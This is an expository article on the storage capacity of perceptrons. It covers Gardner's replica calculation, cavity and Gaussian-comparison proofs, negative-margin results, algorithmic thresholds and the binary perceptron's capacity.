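⟨Vᵐ⟩ ≈ ∫ dQ exp{d[½ ln det Q + α ln P(Q)]}

The integral was over md weights and is now over m(m − 1)/2 overlaps. Since d multiplies the whole exponent, the Q that maximizes the exponent dominates the integral when d is large, so the problem reduces to finding that Q. The input distribution hardly matters. If the coordinates are ±1 instead of Gaussian, the sums w_a·x/√d are still nearly Gaussian for typical weight vectors, by the central limit theorem.

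### One overlap for every pair

One has to guess the form of Q before letting m go to zero, because a matrix with no rows has no entries to optimize. The simplest guess, replica symmetry, is that every pair of different copies has the same overlap q. Both terms then become explicit functions of m.

The determinant of an m × m matrix with ones on the diagonal and q everywhere else is (1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹[1 + (m − 1)q]. For small m, its logarithm is about m[ln(1 − q) + q/(1 − q)].

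For the probability term, m Gaussian variables with pairwise correlation q can be written as √q t + √(1−q) z_a, where all copies share t and each has its own z_a. Once t is fixed, the copies are independent, and each exceeds κ with probability H((κ − √q t)/√(1−q)). P(Q) is the average over t of the mth power of this probability, and for small m, ln P(Q) is m times the average of ln H.

Dividing by m gives the logarithm of the typical volume per dimension. Writing ∫Dt for an average over a standard normal variable t, φ is the stationary value, as q varies, of

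½[ln(1−q) + q/(1−q)] + α∫Dt ln H((κ − √q t)/√(1−q))

The first term comes from the geometry of the sphere, and the second from the examples. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives an equation that is easy to solve numerically:

q = α(1−q) ∫Dt [G(u)/H(u)]², with u = (κ − √q t)/√(1−q)

Here G is the standard normal density. The search for Q was for a maximum, but the stationary point is a minimum in q because the number of pairs of copies, m(m − 1)/2, is negative when m is between 0 and 1.

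This derivation takes three steps without justifying them. First, it computes ⟨Vᵐ⟩ for whole numbers m and then uses the formula for m near zero, although a function's values at the whole numbers do not in general determine its values in between. Second, it lets d go to infinity before m goes to zero, whereas the definition requires the opposite order. Third, it assumes replica symmetry, which is a guess. In *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem*, Györgyi concedes that quite a few scientists distrust a limit with zero copies. He trusts such calculations because, he says, many simulations agree with them and none refute them.

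### What the overlap measures

The number q in the formula is the overlap of two weight vectors picked at random from the solutions to the same typical dataset. Solving the equation at κ = 0 shows how the solutions become more similar as examples are added.

| Load α | Overlap q of two random solutions | Angle between them | Share of the volume that the next example typically leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
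| 0 | 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 76° | 45% |
| 0.84 | 0.5 | 60° | 37% |
| 1.70 | 0.9 | 26° | 4% |
| 2 | 1 | 0° | 0% |

The last column is the exponential of ∫Dt ln H, which is the geometric mean of the share of solutions that survives. When the solutions are spread over much of the sphere, a new hyperplane usually cuts the set somewhere near its middle. When they are bunched together, the hyperplane often misses the set, so either all of them survive or none do. The arithmetic mean is one half in both cases, but the geometric mean falls toward zero as the solutions bunch more tightly.

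The formula also shows that the typical volume can be far smaller than the average. With d = 100 and 170 examples, the average volume is 2⁻¹⁷⁰, or about 10⁻⁵¹, while the typical volume is about 10⁻⁹¹ to leading order.

At a fixed load, the overlap also increases with the margin. Malatesta concludes that the more robust solutions occupy a smaller part of the set. They are also exponentially rarer, since φ falls as κ rises.

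### Where the volume vanishes

At capacity, q reaches 1. This is a sensible criterion for the spherical perceptron because its solution set is convex, so the solutions form a single connected piece and the last remaining ones must be close together. The capacity therefore depends on how the two terms of the formula behave when 1 − q is very small.

The geometric term is then dominated by 1/(2(1−q)). In the other term, the argument of H is (κ − t)/√(1−q) to leading order. If t is greater than κ, this is a large negative number, H is close to 1 and its logarithm is negligible. If t is less than κ, the argument is large and positive, and ln H(u) is close to −u²/2, which equals −(κ − t)²/(2(1−q)). The sum of the two terms is therefore approximately

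[1 − αB(κ)]/(2(1−q)), where B(κ) = ∫Dt (t + κ)² over t from −κ to ∞

(Changing the sign of t turns the integral over t < κ into this form.) If αB(κ) is less than 1, the function rises to plus infinity as q approaches 1, so its minimum is at some smaller q and φ is finite. If αB(κ) is greater than 1, the function falls to minus infinity, and no positive volume remains. The capacity is the load at which the sign changes:

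α_c(κ) = 1/B(κ) = 1 / ∫Dt (t + κ)² over t from −κ to ∞

At κ = 0 the integral covers half of a normal distribution with variance 1, so B = 1/2 and the capacity is 2, as Cover found. For other margins, B(κ) = κG(κ) + (κ² + 1)H(−κ).

| Margin κ | Capacity α_c | Examples for d = 1,000 | 1/(1 + κ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 961 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 520 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 200 | 0.20 |
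| 2.5 | 0.138 | 138 | 0.138 |

A margin of 1 reduces the capacity by almost three quarters, even though it is small compared with the inputs' length of about √d. In 10,000 dimensions, the inputs have length 100, and a margin of 1 requires each input's direction to be only at least about 0.6 degrees from the hyperplane. The reduction is large because a random hyperplane in high dimensions is close to almost every point, relative to the inputs' length. The distance from a random point to the hyperplane has a standard deviation of 1, whatever d is, so κ = 1 requires every example to be at least one standard deviation away, which is farther than most random points are.

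For large margins, the capacity falls as 1/κ². When there are few examples, the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, and the weight vector w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/√n has squared length of about d. Each example then lies about √(d/n) = 1/√α from the hyperplane, so this weight vector achieves a margin of κ up to a load of about 1/κ². At large margins, no other weight vector achieves a much larger margin at the same load.

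Apart from its scale, this is the weight vector that Hopfield's rule assigns to a neuron. The inputs are not exactly perpendicular, so its stabilities scatter around 1/√α with a standard deviation of 1. At the limiting load of 0.138 they average 2.7, and about 0.4% are negative, so those neurons flip. Their wrong states disturb other neurons, and the errors grow until about 1.5% of the network is wrong. At the same load, the best weight vector gives every example a stability of at least 2.5.

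A memory network needs this margin to recover stored patterns from damaged copies. At κ = 0, it is only guaranteed to stay in a pattern that it is already in. As Mézard notes, several groups had shown that patterns with larger stabilities have larger basins of attraction, meaning that the network returns to them from a wider range of starting states. If a random 5% of a neuron's inputs flip, a stability of 2.5 falls to 2.25 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the neuron almost certainly still gives the right answer. With a stability of 0.1, it would be wrong about 40% of the time.

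### Adding one example, then one weight

In 1989, Mézard rederived Gardner's results without using replicas, by the cavity method. This method adds one element to a large system and requires the enlarged system to have the same statistics as the original.

The first element to add is an example. A weight vector drawn at random from the set that fits the existing n examples is the sum of the set's average vector, whose squared length is qd, and a deviation whose squared length is (1 − q)d. The new input is independent of both, so its stability has a Gaussian distribution over the solutions, with mean h and variance 1 − q. The mean h itself varies from dataset to dataset with variance q. The share of the solutions that classifies the new example with margin κ is H((κ − h)/√(1−q)). Averaging the logarithm of this share over h gives ∫Dt ln H, the same expression that the replica calculation gave.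 The second term in Gardner's formula is the typical loss of log-volume per example, multiplied by the number of examples per dimension.

Next, Mézard added a weight, together with a new coordinate for every input. This changes each stability by an amount of order 1/√d, which can push an example below the margin only if its stability was already close to κ. Only these examples restrict the new weight. The density of stabilities near κ, which follows from the first step, therefore determines how the new weight is distributed over the solutions. Requiring the new weight to behave like all the others gives the equation for q.

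The two additions show what replica symmetry means physically. Mézard identified two assumptions behind it. Across the set of solutions, different weights are only weakly correlated, and so are the stabilities of different examples. Both assumptions would fail if the solutions formed several distant clusters, because knowing a few of a solution's weights would then reveal which cluster it belonged to, and hence a good deal about its other weights.

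A shorter route leads to the capacity formula alone. For Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, α_c(κ) is also the answer to a reversed question about the largest margin that a weight vector can achieve at a given load. Support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, find the weight vector with this margin. It has the form

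w = (c₁y₁x₁ + … + cₙyₙxₙ)/√d

where cᵢ is positive for examples exactly at the margin, the support vectors, and zero for examples beyond it. Each cᵢ can be read as a push that example i needs. The other examples alone would give it some stability t, which is a standard normal variable. If t is at least κ, no push is necessary. If t is less than κ, the push has to be κ − t. The squared pushes add up to the squared length of w, which is fixed at d, so n times the average of (κ − t)² over t < κ equals d. This is the condition αB(κ) = 1.

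This argument gives the right answer, but Clark and Sompolinsky point out that it wrongly treats the pushes as independent of the inputs. The error appears when the length of w is computed another way, using the fact that every support vector has stability exactly κ. At κ = 1, this gives a squared length of 0.56d instead of d.

Their corrected version is a cavity calculation with the weights on one side and the pushes on the other. When a new example pushes the weight vector, the existing support vectors push back, so the example gains only a fraction of the stability it otherwise would. This fraction is 1 minus the number of support vectors divided by d. At κ = 1, there are 0.52 examples per dimension and about 84% of them are support vectors, so the fraction is 1 − 0.84 × 0.52 = 0.56. Every push must therefore be 1/0.56 times as large, which makes the two ways of computing the length agree.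 The factor cancels from the capacity because scaling all the pushes equally does not change the hyperplane.

Clark and Sompolinsky's derivation is easier to adapt to new problems than Mézard's, since it uses only the conditions that the best weight vector satisfies. For the same reason, it gives neither the volume of solutions below capacity nor the number of errors above it.

### Cover's premises and Gardner's

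The two methods agree on the number 2, but they start from different premises and produce different information.

| | Cover's count | Gardner's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any points in general position | Random, with independent coordinates |
| Size | Exact for every n and d | Limit of large n and d |
| Margin | Zero | Any κ of zero or more |
| Weights | Any direction | Any direction, or a restricted set |
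| Result | Number of separable labelings | Typical volume and overlap of the solutions |
| Status when published | Proved | Several unproved steps |

Cover assumes much less about the inputs than Gardner does, and his formula gives the width of the transition at finite d, which Gardner's leading-order calculation does not. But the capacity with a margin κ depends on the inputs' lengths and angles, so calculating it requires some assumption about their distribution. Doubling every input, for example, doubles every achievable margin, so the meaning of a given κ depends on the scale of the inputs.

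The volume calculation needs stronger premises, but it can be applied to many variants of the problem. Restricting the weights to +1 and −1 changes only the geometric term, although assuming replica symmetry then gives the wrong capacity. In the 1987 letter, Gardner found that the optimal capacity is higher for patterns in which one state is more common than the other. One can also change how the classifier turns its weighted sum into an answer, as Benatti and colleagues did for a model of a quantum perceptron. Its capacity is again 2 with the usual step from −1 to +1, but if the output oscillates as the weighted sum grows, the capacity rises with the frequency of the oscillation and can diverge. They call this a "pseudo quantum advantage" because a classical device with the same oscillating output would have it too.

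The lack of a proof was a weakness at the time, because the agreement with Cover's theorem tested the formula only at κ = 0. *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem* (2001) later proved the volume formula for all values of α.

### Allowing some errors

Above capacity V is zero, and the volume gives no information about how close a classifier can come to a perfect fit. In 1988 Gardner and the physicist Bernard Derrida extended the method to this case. They defined the energy E(w) of a weight vector as the number of examples whose stability is below κ, and replaced the volume with

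Z = ∫ dμ(w) e^(−βE(w))

where dμ(w) denotes the uniform average over the sphere. Each error multiplies a weight vector's contribution by e^(−β), where β is a positive number that plays the part of an inverse temperature. As β goes to infinity only perfect solutions count, and Z becomes V. If there are no perfect solutions, the weight vectors with the fewest errors dominate instead, and ln Z gives their number of errors.

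The replica calculation hardly changes. Each example contributes a factor of 1 if the weight vector classifies it correctly and e^(−β) if it doesn't, so H in the second term becomes e^(−β) + (1 − e^(−β))H. Below capacity, this reproduces the earlier results. Above capacity, the replica-symmetric solution is unstable, meaning that a small difference between the overlaps of different pairs of copies tends to grow.

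The geometry suggests why. If a classifier is allowed 100 errors, the misclassified examples can be any of many different sets of 100. For each set, the weight vectors that classify all the other examples correctly form a convex region, but the union of these regions is not convex. Two nearly optimal weight vectors may misclassify mostly the same examples and lie close together, or misclassify different ones and lie far apart, so one number can no longer describe the overlap of a typical pair.

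The usual remedy is to sort the copies into groups, with one overlap inside a group and a smaller one between groups, and to divide the groups again if necessary. Researchers had tried one and two levels of grouping, then showed that no finite number of levels gives a stable solution. Györgyi and Reimann instead used a continuous hierarchy, which the physicist Giorgio Parisi had invented for disordered magnets, and proposed that it gives the exact answer. According to Györgyi, it changes the minimum fraction of errors only slightly compared with the unstable solutions, but has a large effect on the distributions of overlaps and stabilities. In simulations, he and Reimann found a distribution of stabilities closer to the theoretical curve than earlier numerical results.

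The task also becomes harder for algorithms. Below capacity, simple training procedures find a separating hyperplane. Above capacity, minimizing the number of errors is an NP-complete problem, for which no efficient general algorithm is known. Györgyi reports that numerical methods already begin to need excessive computing power as the load approaches capacity.

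## Proofs of Gardner's formula and the case of negative margins

A proof of Gardner's formula that doesn't use replicas avoids the limit of zero replicas and the exchange of limits. Replica symmetry is harder to avoid because it is a claim about the solutions, namely that a single overlap q describes a typical pair of them. This claim is false if the solutions form several distant clusters.

### Why one overlap is enough

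For κ ≥ 0 the solutions cannot form separate clusters, because the conditions define a convex region. The sphere is not convex, but allowing weight vectors shorter than √d fills it in. As Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021) note in *Tractability from overparametrization*, this creates no false solutions when the margin is positive. Stretching a shorter solution to length √d multiplies all its stabilities by the same factor greater than 1, so none falls below κ.

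A connected set could still consist of two large lobes joined by a thin neck, and pairs of solutions would then have two typical overlaps instead of one. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem rules out this shape for convex sets. If parallel hyperplanes slice a convex body in d dimensions, the (d − 1)th root of a slice's volume is a concave function of the slice's position, so the volume cannot shrink and then grow again.

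Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi built their proof on this theorem in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*. They first consider any convex region with an energy function that curves upward in every direction, and draw a point with probability proportional to e^(−energy). Along any fixed direction, the point's deviation from the average stays bounded as d grows, even though the weight vectors have a length of about √d. So the squared covariance of two weights, averaged over all pairs, is at most of order 1/d, and two random points almost always have nearly the same overlap. Convexity therefore implies that different weights are only weakly correlated, which Mézard had to assume.

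The second step is a rigorous version of the cavity method. It requires a smoothed problem, in which an example whose stability is slightly below κ reduces a weight vector's contribution instead of eliminating it. The last step removes the smoothing. This was technically the hardest part, although Shcherbina and Tirozzi had expected it to be easy. It was fairly simple to show that the volume is at most Gardner's value, but much harder to prove the matching lower bound.

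Their theorem covers inputs whose coordinates are independently +1 or −1, and every κ ≥ 0. Below α_c(κ), the mean of the log-volume per dimension tends to Gardner's φ and its variance tends to zero. Above α_c(κ), the mean tends to minus infinity. In *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024) state the same result for Gaussian inputs at zero margin.

The mathematician Michel Talagrand had already proved that the log-volume per dimension is nearly the same for almost all datasets. He later confirmed Gardner's predictions by a related but somewhat different approach and published a detailed account in two monographs on spin glasses.

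### A shorter proof by Gaussian comparison

A volume that shrinks faster than any exponential could still contain a few solutions. In *Another look at the Gardner problem*, Stojnic (2013) gives a shorter proof that addresses existence directly and never computes the volume. Let all labels be +1, let the inputs be Gaussian, and write u = w/√d, so that u has length 1 and the stability of example i is xᵢ·u. Define

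ξ = min over u, max over λ, of Σ λᵢ(κ − xᵢ·u)

where λ ranges over vectors of length 1 with no negative coordinates. If some u gives every example a stability of at least κ, no term of its sum is positive, so ξ ≤ 0. If every u leaves some example short of κ, placing all of λ on that example makes the sum positive, so ξ > 0. The sign of ξ therefore determines whether a solution exists.

The sum Σ λᵢ xᵢ·u is hard to analyze because it involves nd random numbers. Gordon's inequality, a theorem about Gaussian processes, allows a comparison with a much simpler expression, g·λ + h·u, where g consists of n independent standard normal variables and h of d. To make the variances equal, one adds a single standard normal variable z to the original sum. For two choices (u, λ) and (u′, λ′), the covariances are then

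- (λ·λ′)(u·u′) + 1 for the original sum with z,
- λ·λ′ + u·u′ for the simple expression.

The first minus the second is (1 − λ·λ′)(1 − u·u′), which is never negative and is zero when u = u′. These are the conditions for Gordon's inequality, which implies that the min-max of the original sum is at least as likely to exceed any given level as the min-max of the simple expression. This still holds after adding κΣλᵢ to both, and the minus sign in front of xᵢ·u does not matter because the inputs are symmetric.

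The simple problem has an explicit answer. The minimum over u is −‖h‖, which is close to −√d. The maximum over λ is the length of the vector with coordinates (κ + gᵢ)₊, where a₊ equals a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. This length is close to √(n E[(κ + g)₊²]), where g is now one standard normal variable. Up to terms much smaller than √d, ξ is therefore at least

√(n E[(κ + g)₊²]) − √d

with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast. If α E[(κ + g)₊²] is greater than 1, ξ is positive and there is no solution.

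The other direction requires convexity. For κ > 0, u may range over the whole ball. Both u and λ then belong to convex sets, and exchanging the minimum and the maximum does not change the result. With their roles reversed, a second application of Gordon's inequality shows that a solution exists with high probability if α E[(κ + g)₊²] is less than 1. The capacity therefore satisfies

α E[(κ + g)₊²] = 1

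The expectation equals ∫Dt (t + κ)² over t from −κ to ∞, which is B(κ) in Gardner's formula. If κ = 1 and d = 1,000, each example adds about 1.92 to the squared length of the first vector, and the squared length of h is about 1,000. The two squared lengths are equal at about 520 examples.

### A random subspace and a cone

At zero margin this result has a geometric interpretation. With all labels +1, each weight vector w gives a list of n numbers, x₁·w to xₙ·w. As w varies, these lists fill a d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space, and for Gaussian inputs the subspace has a uniformly random orientation. A perfect fit exists if the subspace meets the positive orthant, the set of lists whose n numbers are all positive.

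Two subspaces of n-dimensional space in general position share more than the origin if their dimensions add up to more than n. Dennis Amelunxen and coauthors showed that nearly the same rule holds when a convex cone replaces one of the subspaces and its statistical dimension replaces the ordinary dimension. The statistical dimension is the average squared length of a standard Gaussian vector's projection onto the cone. For a subspace, it equals the ordinary dimension. Projecting onto the positive orthant sets the negative coordinates to zero, which removes half of the squared length on average, so the orthant's statistical dimension is n/2. The random d-dimensional subspace therefore shares more than the origin with the orthant when d + n/2 > n, or n < 2d, which is Cover's threshold.

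The rule also applies when a linear function has to rank n random examples in a prescribed order instead of labeling them. The cone of increasing lists has a statistical dimension of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 7.5 for n = 1,000. Ranking 1,000 random examples therefore takes about 993 dimensions, compared with about 500 for labeling them.

### Finding the solution

Convexity also makes solutions easy to find. At zero margin, any separating weight vector can be scaled up until yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. These are linear inequalities, so linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time whenever one exists. If there is none, it proves this by finding nonnegative coefficients, not all zero, that make the weighted sum of the signed examples yᵢxᵢ zero. For a positive margin, minimizing the length of w under the same inequalities gives the hyperplane with the largest margin.

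The perceptron rule, which is simpler still, starts from w = 0 and adds yx to w whenever it finds a misclassified example. Suppose some unit vector u classifies every example with margin κ. Each update then increases w·u by at least κ. It increases the squared length of w by at most ‖x‖², or about d, because w·(yx) was not positive before the update. After T updates, w·u is at least Tκ and the length of w is at most √(Td). Since w·u cannot exceed the length of w, T is at most d/κ². Gardner's formula gives the largest margin available at each load, and substituting it for κ gives a numerical bound on the number of updates.

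| Load α | Largest margin | Most updates needed for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 0.96 | 0.5 | about 4,000 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | about 29,000 |
| 1.9 | 0.032 | about 957,000 |

The rule thus succeeds all the way up to capacity, though the guarantee weakens rapidly near it. Above capacity it never stops.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

At zero margin, Cover's count applies to any inputs in general position. With a margin, the proofs above cover inputs with Gaussian or ±1 coordinates, and the capacity is the same for both, as the replica calculation predicts. Stojnic calls replacing ±1 inputs with Gaussian ones routine but omits the proof. He later extended the claim to essentially any independent coordinates that obey the central limit theorem.

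The coordinates of an input must be independent, however; being uncorrelated is not enough. Suppose each Gaussian input is multiplied by its own random factor s, making some inputs long and others short. The factor has no effect at zero margin, but at margin κ it changes the requirement for that input to κ/s. The comparison argument then gives α E[(κ/s + g)₊²] = 1. If s² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the average squared length does not change, but the capacity at κ = 1 falls from 0.52 to 0.44 because the short inputs reduce it by more than the long ones raise it.

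The capacity also depends on the mean of the coordinates, even at zero margin, if the labels have the same bias. That happens in Gardner's model of memory when one state is more common than the other. If 75% of the states are +1, Stojnic's formula, which agrees with Gardner's, gives a capacity of about 2.41 instead of 2. Because all inputs have the same nonzero mean, the sum of the weights acts as a bias term, which the classifier can use to favor the more common label.

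### Negative margins

Setting κ below zero allows examples to lie on the wrong side of the hyperplane, up to a distance of |κ|, so a solution no longer has to be a perfect fit. Montanari and colleagues describe a case in which one might want such a classifier. Suppose two classes are separable with margin κ₀, but each measurement has an error of length up to r > κ₀. The measured data may not be separable, but the correct hyperplane still achieves the negative margin κ₀ − r.

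With a negative margin, each example removes a cap smaller than a hemisphere from the sphere of weight vectors. The remaining set is a sphere with n holes, which need not be convex or even connected. Allowing vectors inside the sphere does not help, because w = 0 then satisfies every condition, and stretching a short vector to full length makes its negative stabilities worse. Finding a solution means finding a long vector in a polytope that contains the origin, which is not a convex problem. Physicists study it as a simple model of jamming in packed spheres, since the holes resemble the regions that the center of a sphere cannot enter when n other spheres are fixed in place.

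Only half of the comparison argument holds when κ is negative. The proof that no solution exists when α E[(κ + g)₊²] is greater than 1 does not depend on the sign of κ, so Gardner's formula remains an upper bound on the capacity, as Talagrand conjectured and Stojnic proved. The other half fails because exchanging the minimum and the maximum requires convexity, which the problem no longer has.

For a lower bound, Montanari and colleagues analyze an algorithm that picks a random direction v and maximizes v·w over all w in the ball that satisfy every condition, which is a convex problem. If the maximizer lies on the surface of the ball, it is a solution. They prove that the algorithm finds a solution with high probability when the load is below 1/Φ(κ), where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below κ, and that it fails above that load. At the threshold, nΦ(κ) = d,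 so the average number of examples that a random weight vector leaves below κ equals the number of dimensions.

| Margin κ | The algorithm succeeds up to a load of | No solution exists above a load of (Gardner's formula) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| −1 | 6.3 | 13.3 |
| −1.5 | 15.0 | 43.8 |
| −2 | 44.0 | 173 |

The gap widens quickly, and much of it arises because Gardner's formula is too high. *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) used a stronger version of the comparison to lower the upper bound, according to limited numerical calculations. Montanari and colleagues use the same approach, applying Gordon's inequality to an exponential of the cost, and obtain an upper bound below Gardner's formula for every negative κ. The assumption of replica symmetry therefore gives the wrong capacity at these margins.

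They also prove a lower bound that matches to leading order when κ is very negative. It uses the second moment of the volume, but the plain volume would not work. Solutions tend to lean toward the sum of the signed examples, so two of them usually have a positive overlap, and such pairs dominate the second moment. The remedy is to give less weight to solutions with large stabilities, so that the average stability is zero and the lean disappears. The resulting capacity is

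α_c(κ) ≈ ln|κ| / Φ(κ)

as κ tends to minus infinity, compared with κ²/(2Φ(κ)) for Gardner's formula. At κ = −10, the leading terms differ by a factor of about 22. The algorithm's threshold of 1/Φ(κ) is too low by a factor of only ln 10, or 2.3.

For moderate κ, Stojnic (2023) computes much more precise estimates in *Fl RDT based ultimate lowering of the negative spherical perceptron capacity*. He repeats the comparison at several levels, much as physicists divide replicas into groups and subgroups. At the third level, the estimates change by only about 0.1%.

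An exact description followed in 2026. Chen and Mourrat (2026) report in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models* that several recent papers obtained formulas for the limit of Gardner and Derrida's ln Z per dimension, at every load and every value of β. *Free energy fluctuations of symmetric perceptron models up to and including criticality* (2026) calls the general case a significant open problem that was "resolved only recently". In principle, such a formula determines the capacity at any negative margin. For large β, ln Z gives the smallest possible number of violated conditions, and the capacity is the load at which this number becomes a positive fraction of n.

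Chen and Mourrat also explain how a formula can exist without convexity. They gradually turn on the interaction between weights and examples and show that ln Z should follow a differential equation. The equation's starting function has separate terms for the weights and the examples. The weights' term is convex at any margin, but the examples' term in general is not. The classical solution formulas for such equations require either the whole starting function or the equation's nonlinear term to be convex or concave. Chen and Mourrat prove that for this equation it is enough for one of the two starting terms to be convex. They give a complete proof for a class of classifiers with binary weights and derive a candidate formula for the spherical perceptron.

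### How far algorithms can go

A solution may exist but be hard to find. *Algorithmic pure states for the negative spherical perceptron* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for certain combinations of κ and load. Its output satisfies every condition but has length √(q̄d) for some q̄ below 1. Stretching it to full length changes the margin from κ to κ/√q̄, so the algorithm solves a somewhat easier problem. According to the paper, q̄ should approach 1 near capacity. Montanari and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on a condition on the overlaps, and that in 2021 nobody knew for which κ it holds.

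Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) find the exact limit for a broad class of algorithms in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*. The class includes many gradient-based methods and contains every algorithm whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in the data, where the constant does not depend on the dimension. The theorem covers any bounded, continuous score for the stabilities, and a companion paper covers strict margins.

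Their proof reveals the data gradually, from time 0 to time 1, and tracks each example's stability. If the algorithm does nothing useful, the stability performs Brownian motion and ends as a standard normal variable, as it would for a random weight vector. The algorithm can steer the stabilities by pushing them or by changing how much they fluctuate, but at each moment the mean squared effort per example cannot exceed 1/α, the number of dimensions per example.

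A simple strategy is to let each stability move freely until it falls to κ and then freeze it there. Freezing takes one unit of effort, and a free path reaches κ by time 1 with probability 2Φ(κ), so the strategy stays within the budget up to a load of 1/(2Φ(κ)). At κ = −1, this is 3.2, half of what the convex algorithm achieves. Few paths reach κ early, so most of the budget goes unused until near the end. A better strategy starts damping the stabilities before they reach κ.

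## Weights restricted to plus or minus one

Weights on Gardner's sphere can take any real value, but a device that stores each weight in a single bit allows only two values. The linear classifier for such a device is the binary perceptron, also called the Ising perceptron, in which each of the d weights is +1 or −1. Every weight vector then has length √d, so the 2ᵈ allowed vectors are points on Gardner's sphere, at the corners of a d-dimensional cube. The inputs and labels are random, as before.

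A simple way to get binary weights is to compute real-valued ones and keep only their signs. With weights from Hopfield's rule, this method stores about 0.1 patterns per neuron, according to a result of Haim Sompolinsky that Krauth and Mézard (1989) cite in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*. The capacity is the load that the best choice of signs can reach, regardless of the method used to find those signs.

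### The counting bound

At zero margin, a given weight vector fits all n randomly labeled examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ᵈ weight vectors, so on average 2ᵈ⁻ⁿ of them fit. The probability that at least one fits is no larger than this average. If n exceeds d by 5%, the average is 2^(−0.05d), which approaches zero as d grows. The capacity n/d is therefore at most 1.

Counting bits gives the same bound. The weights contain d bits and n random labels contain n bits, so a classifier can reproduce all the labels only if n is at most d. The spherical perceptron can fit more than one label per weight because its weights have unlimited precision.

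This argument does not show that the capacity equals 1, because the average number of solutions can be far larger than the typical number, as with the Gardner volume. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, traces this gap to the mean of all the solution vectors for a dataset. This mean is not near zero, since solutions lean toward the signed examples, and its position varies between datasets. Datasets in which the mean has an unusual position contribute most of the average count.

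### The criterion that gives 4/π

In 1988, Gardner and Derrida applied the replica method to binary weights. Let s be the logarithm of the typical number of solutions, divided by d. If a single overlap q describes all pairs of solutions, then

s = ∫Dt ln[2 cosh(√r t)] − r(1−q)/2 + α∫Dt ln H((κ − √q t)/√(1−q))

The last term is the same as for the sphere. The first two terms replace the sphere's geometric term and contain a second unknown, r. Across the solutions to one dataset, each weight prefers one sign to the other. Its average value is tanh(h), where h measures the strength of the preference and varies from weight to weight like a normal variable with variance r. The overlap q is the average of the squared mean weights, which gives the first of two equations:

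q = ∫Dt tanh²(√r t)

r = α/(1−q) · ∫Dt [G(u)/H(u)]², with u = (κ − √q t)/√(1−q)

As for the sphere, Gardner and Derrida took the capacity to be the load at which q reaches 1. When q is close to 1, r is large, and almost every weight has the same sign in nearly all solutions. The exceptions are weights whose h happens to be close to zero, and they make 1 − q approximately √(2/(πr)). The first equation therefore requires r(1−q)² to approach 2/π. The second requires the same quantity to approach αB(κ), where B(κ) is the integral from Gardner's capacity formula. Both hold at

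α = 2/(πB(κ))

This load is 2/π, or about 64%, of the spherical capacity 1/B(κ) at every margin. At κ = 0 it is 4/π, about 1.27. Nakajima (2025) proves in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* that for every κ ≥ 0 the two equations have exactly one solution below this load and none at or above it.

The calculation is correct, but its result of 1.27 exceeds the counting bound of 1. Gardner and Derrida recognized that replica symmetry had to fail before this load. The criterion is also unsuitable for a cube. It works on the sphere because the solution set there is convex, but solutions on the cube are separate points, and the last few need not be close together.

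### Where the number of solutions reaches one

Krauth and Mézard correctly took the capacity to be the load at which s falls to zero. A dataset has either no solutions or at least one, so the logarithm of the number of solutions can't be a finite negative number. On a sphere, by contrast, the logarithm of the volume of solutions is negative at every positive load. At κ = 0, s is ln 2 when there are no examples, falls to zero at a load of about 0.833 and is negative above it, so Krauth and Mézard concluded that the capacity is about 0.833. Solving the equations with d = 1,000 gives the following numbers, to leading order.

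| Load α | Average number of solutions | Typical number of solutions | Overlap of two random solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2⁵⁰⁰ | about 2⁴⁵⁴ | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 2²⁵⁰ | about 2¹²⁵ | 0.50 |
| 0.833 | 2¹⁶⁷ | about 1 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Two solutions with overlap q differ in a fraction (1 − q)/2 of their weights. Just below capacity, q is about 0.56, so two random solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights.

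The usual test of replica symmetry checks whether the symmetric solution is stable against small changes. Krauth and Mézard found that the symmetric solution passes this test up to a load of about 1.015, although it is incorrect above 0.833. The test does not detect the error because the correct solution above 0.833 is not a small modification of the symmetric one.

To find it, they allowed errors, weighted each one by e^(−β) as Gardner and Derrida had, and sorted the copies into groups. The equations had a solution only if two copies in the same group had overlap 1. Each group is then a single weight vector, and two different weight vectors have the same overlap q as before. Above a load of 0.833, raising β reduces the number of weight vectors that contribute until, at some finite β, the logarithm of their number per dimension reaches zero. Raising β further leaves the number of errors fixed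 at a positive value, so no perfect fit exists. Below 0.833, the logarithm does not reach zero at any finite β, and the symmetric formula remains valid.

Krauth and Mézard suggested that a capacity of 0.833 "might be exact". They found no new solution with a second level of grouping, at least where they searched. Simulations of small systems had given a capacity of 0.75 ± 0.05, which agrees only marginally with 0.833. A test at a load of 10 was more convincing, as the theory gives a largest achievable margin of −1.508 and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02.

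### Rigorous bounds

For nearly a decade, the counting bound of 1 was the best proved upper bound. In 1998, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche lowered it to 0.9963 and proved that the capacity is above some positive constant. Talagrand obtained similar bounds by a different method a year later.

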